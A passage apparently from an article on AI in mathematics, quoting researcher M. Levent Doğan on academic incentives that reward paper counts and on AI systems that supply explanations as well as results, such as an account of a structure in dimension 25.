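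M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but blames mathematicians' own institutions. Universities and journals have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish, which is also a proxy. Collas (2026) makes a similar point in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calling results the "residue" of mathematical work and arguing that the field's economics had already led people to mistake them for its product. If they are right, limiting AI companies would leave part of the problem in place.

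Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and go no further. Qiushi Engine's account of the movable layer in dimension 25 is some evidence for his doubt, because an AI system supplied the reason as well as the number. Mathematicians still have to learn the explanation, so the medallists' concern about passing ideas from person to person remains. They quickly learned the explanation for OpenAI's 9/4 exponent for matrix multiplication, but few results attract that much attention.
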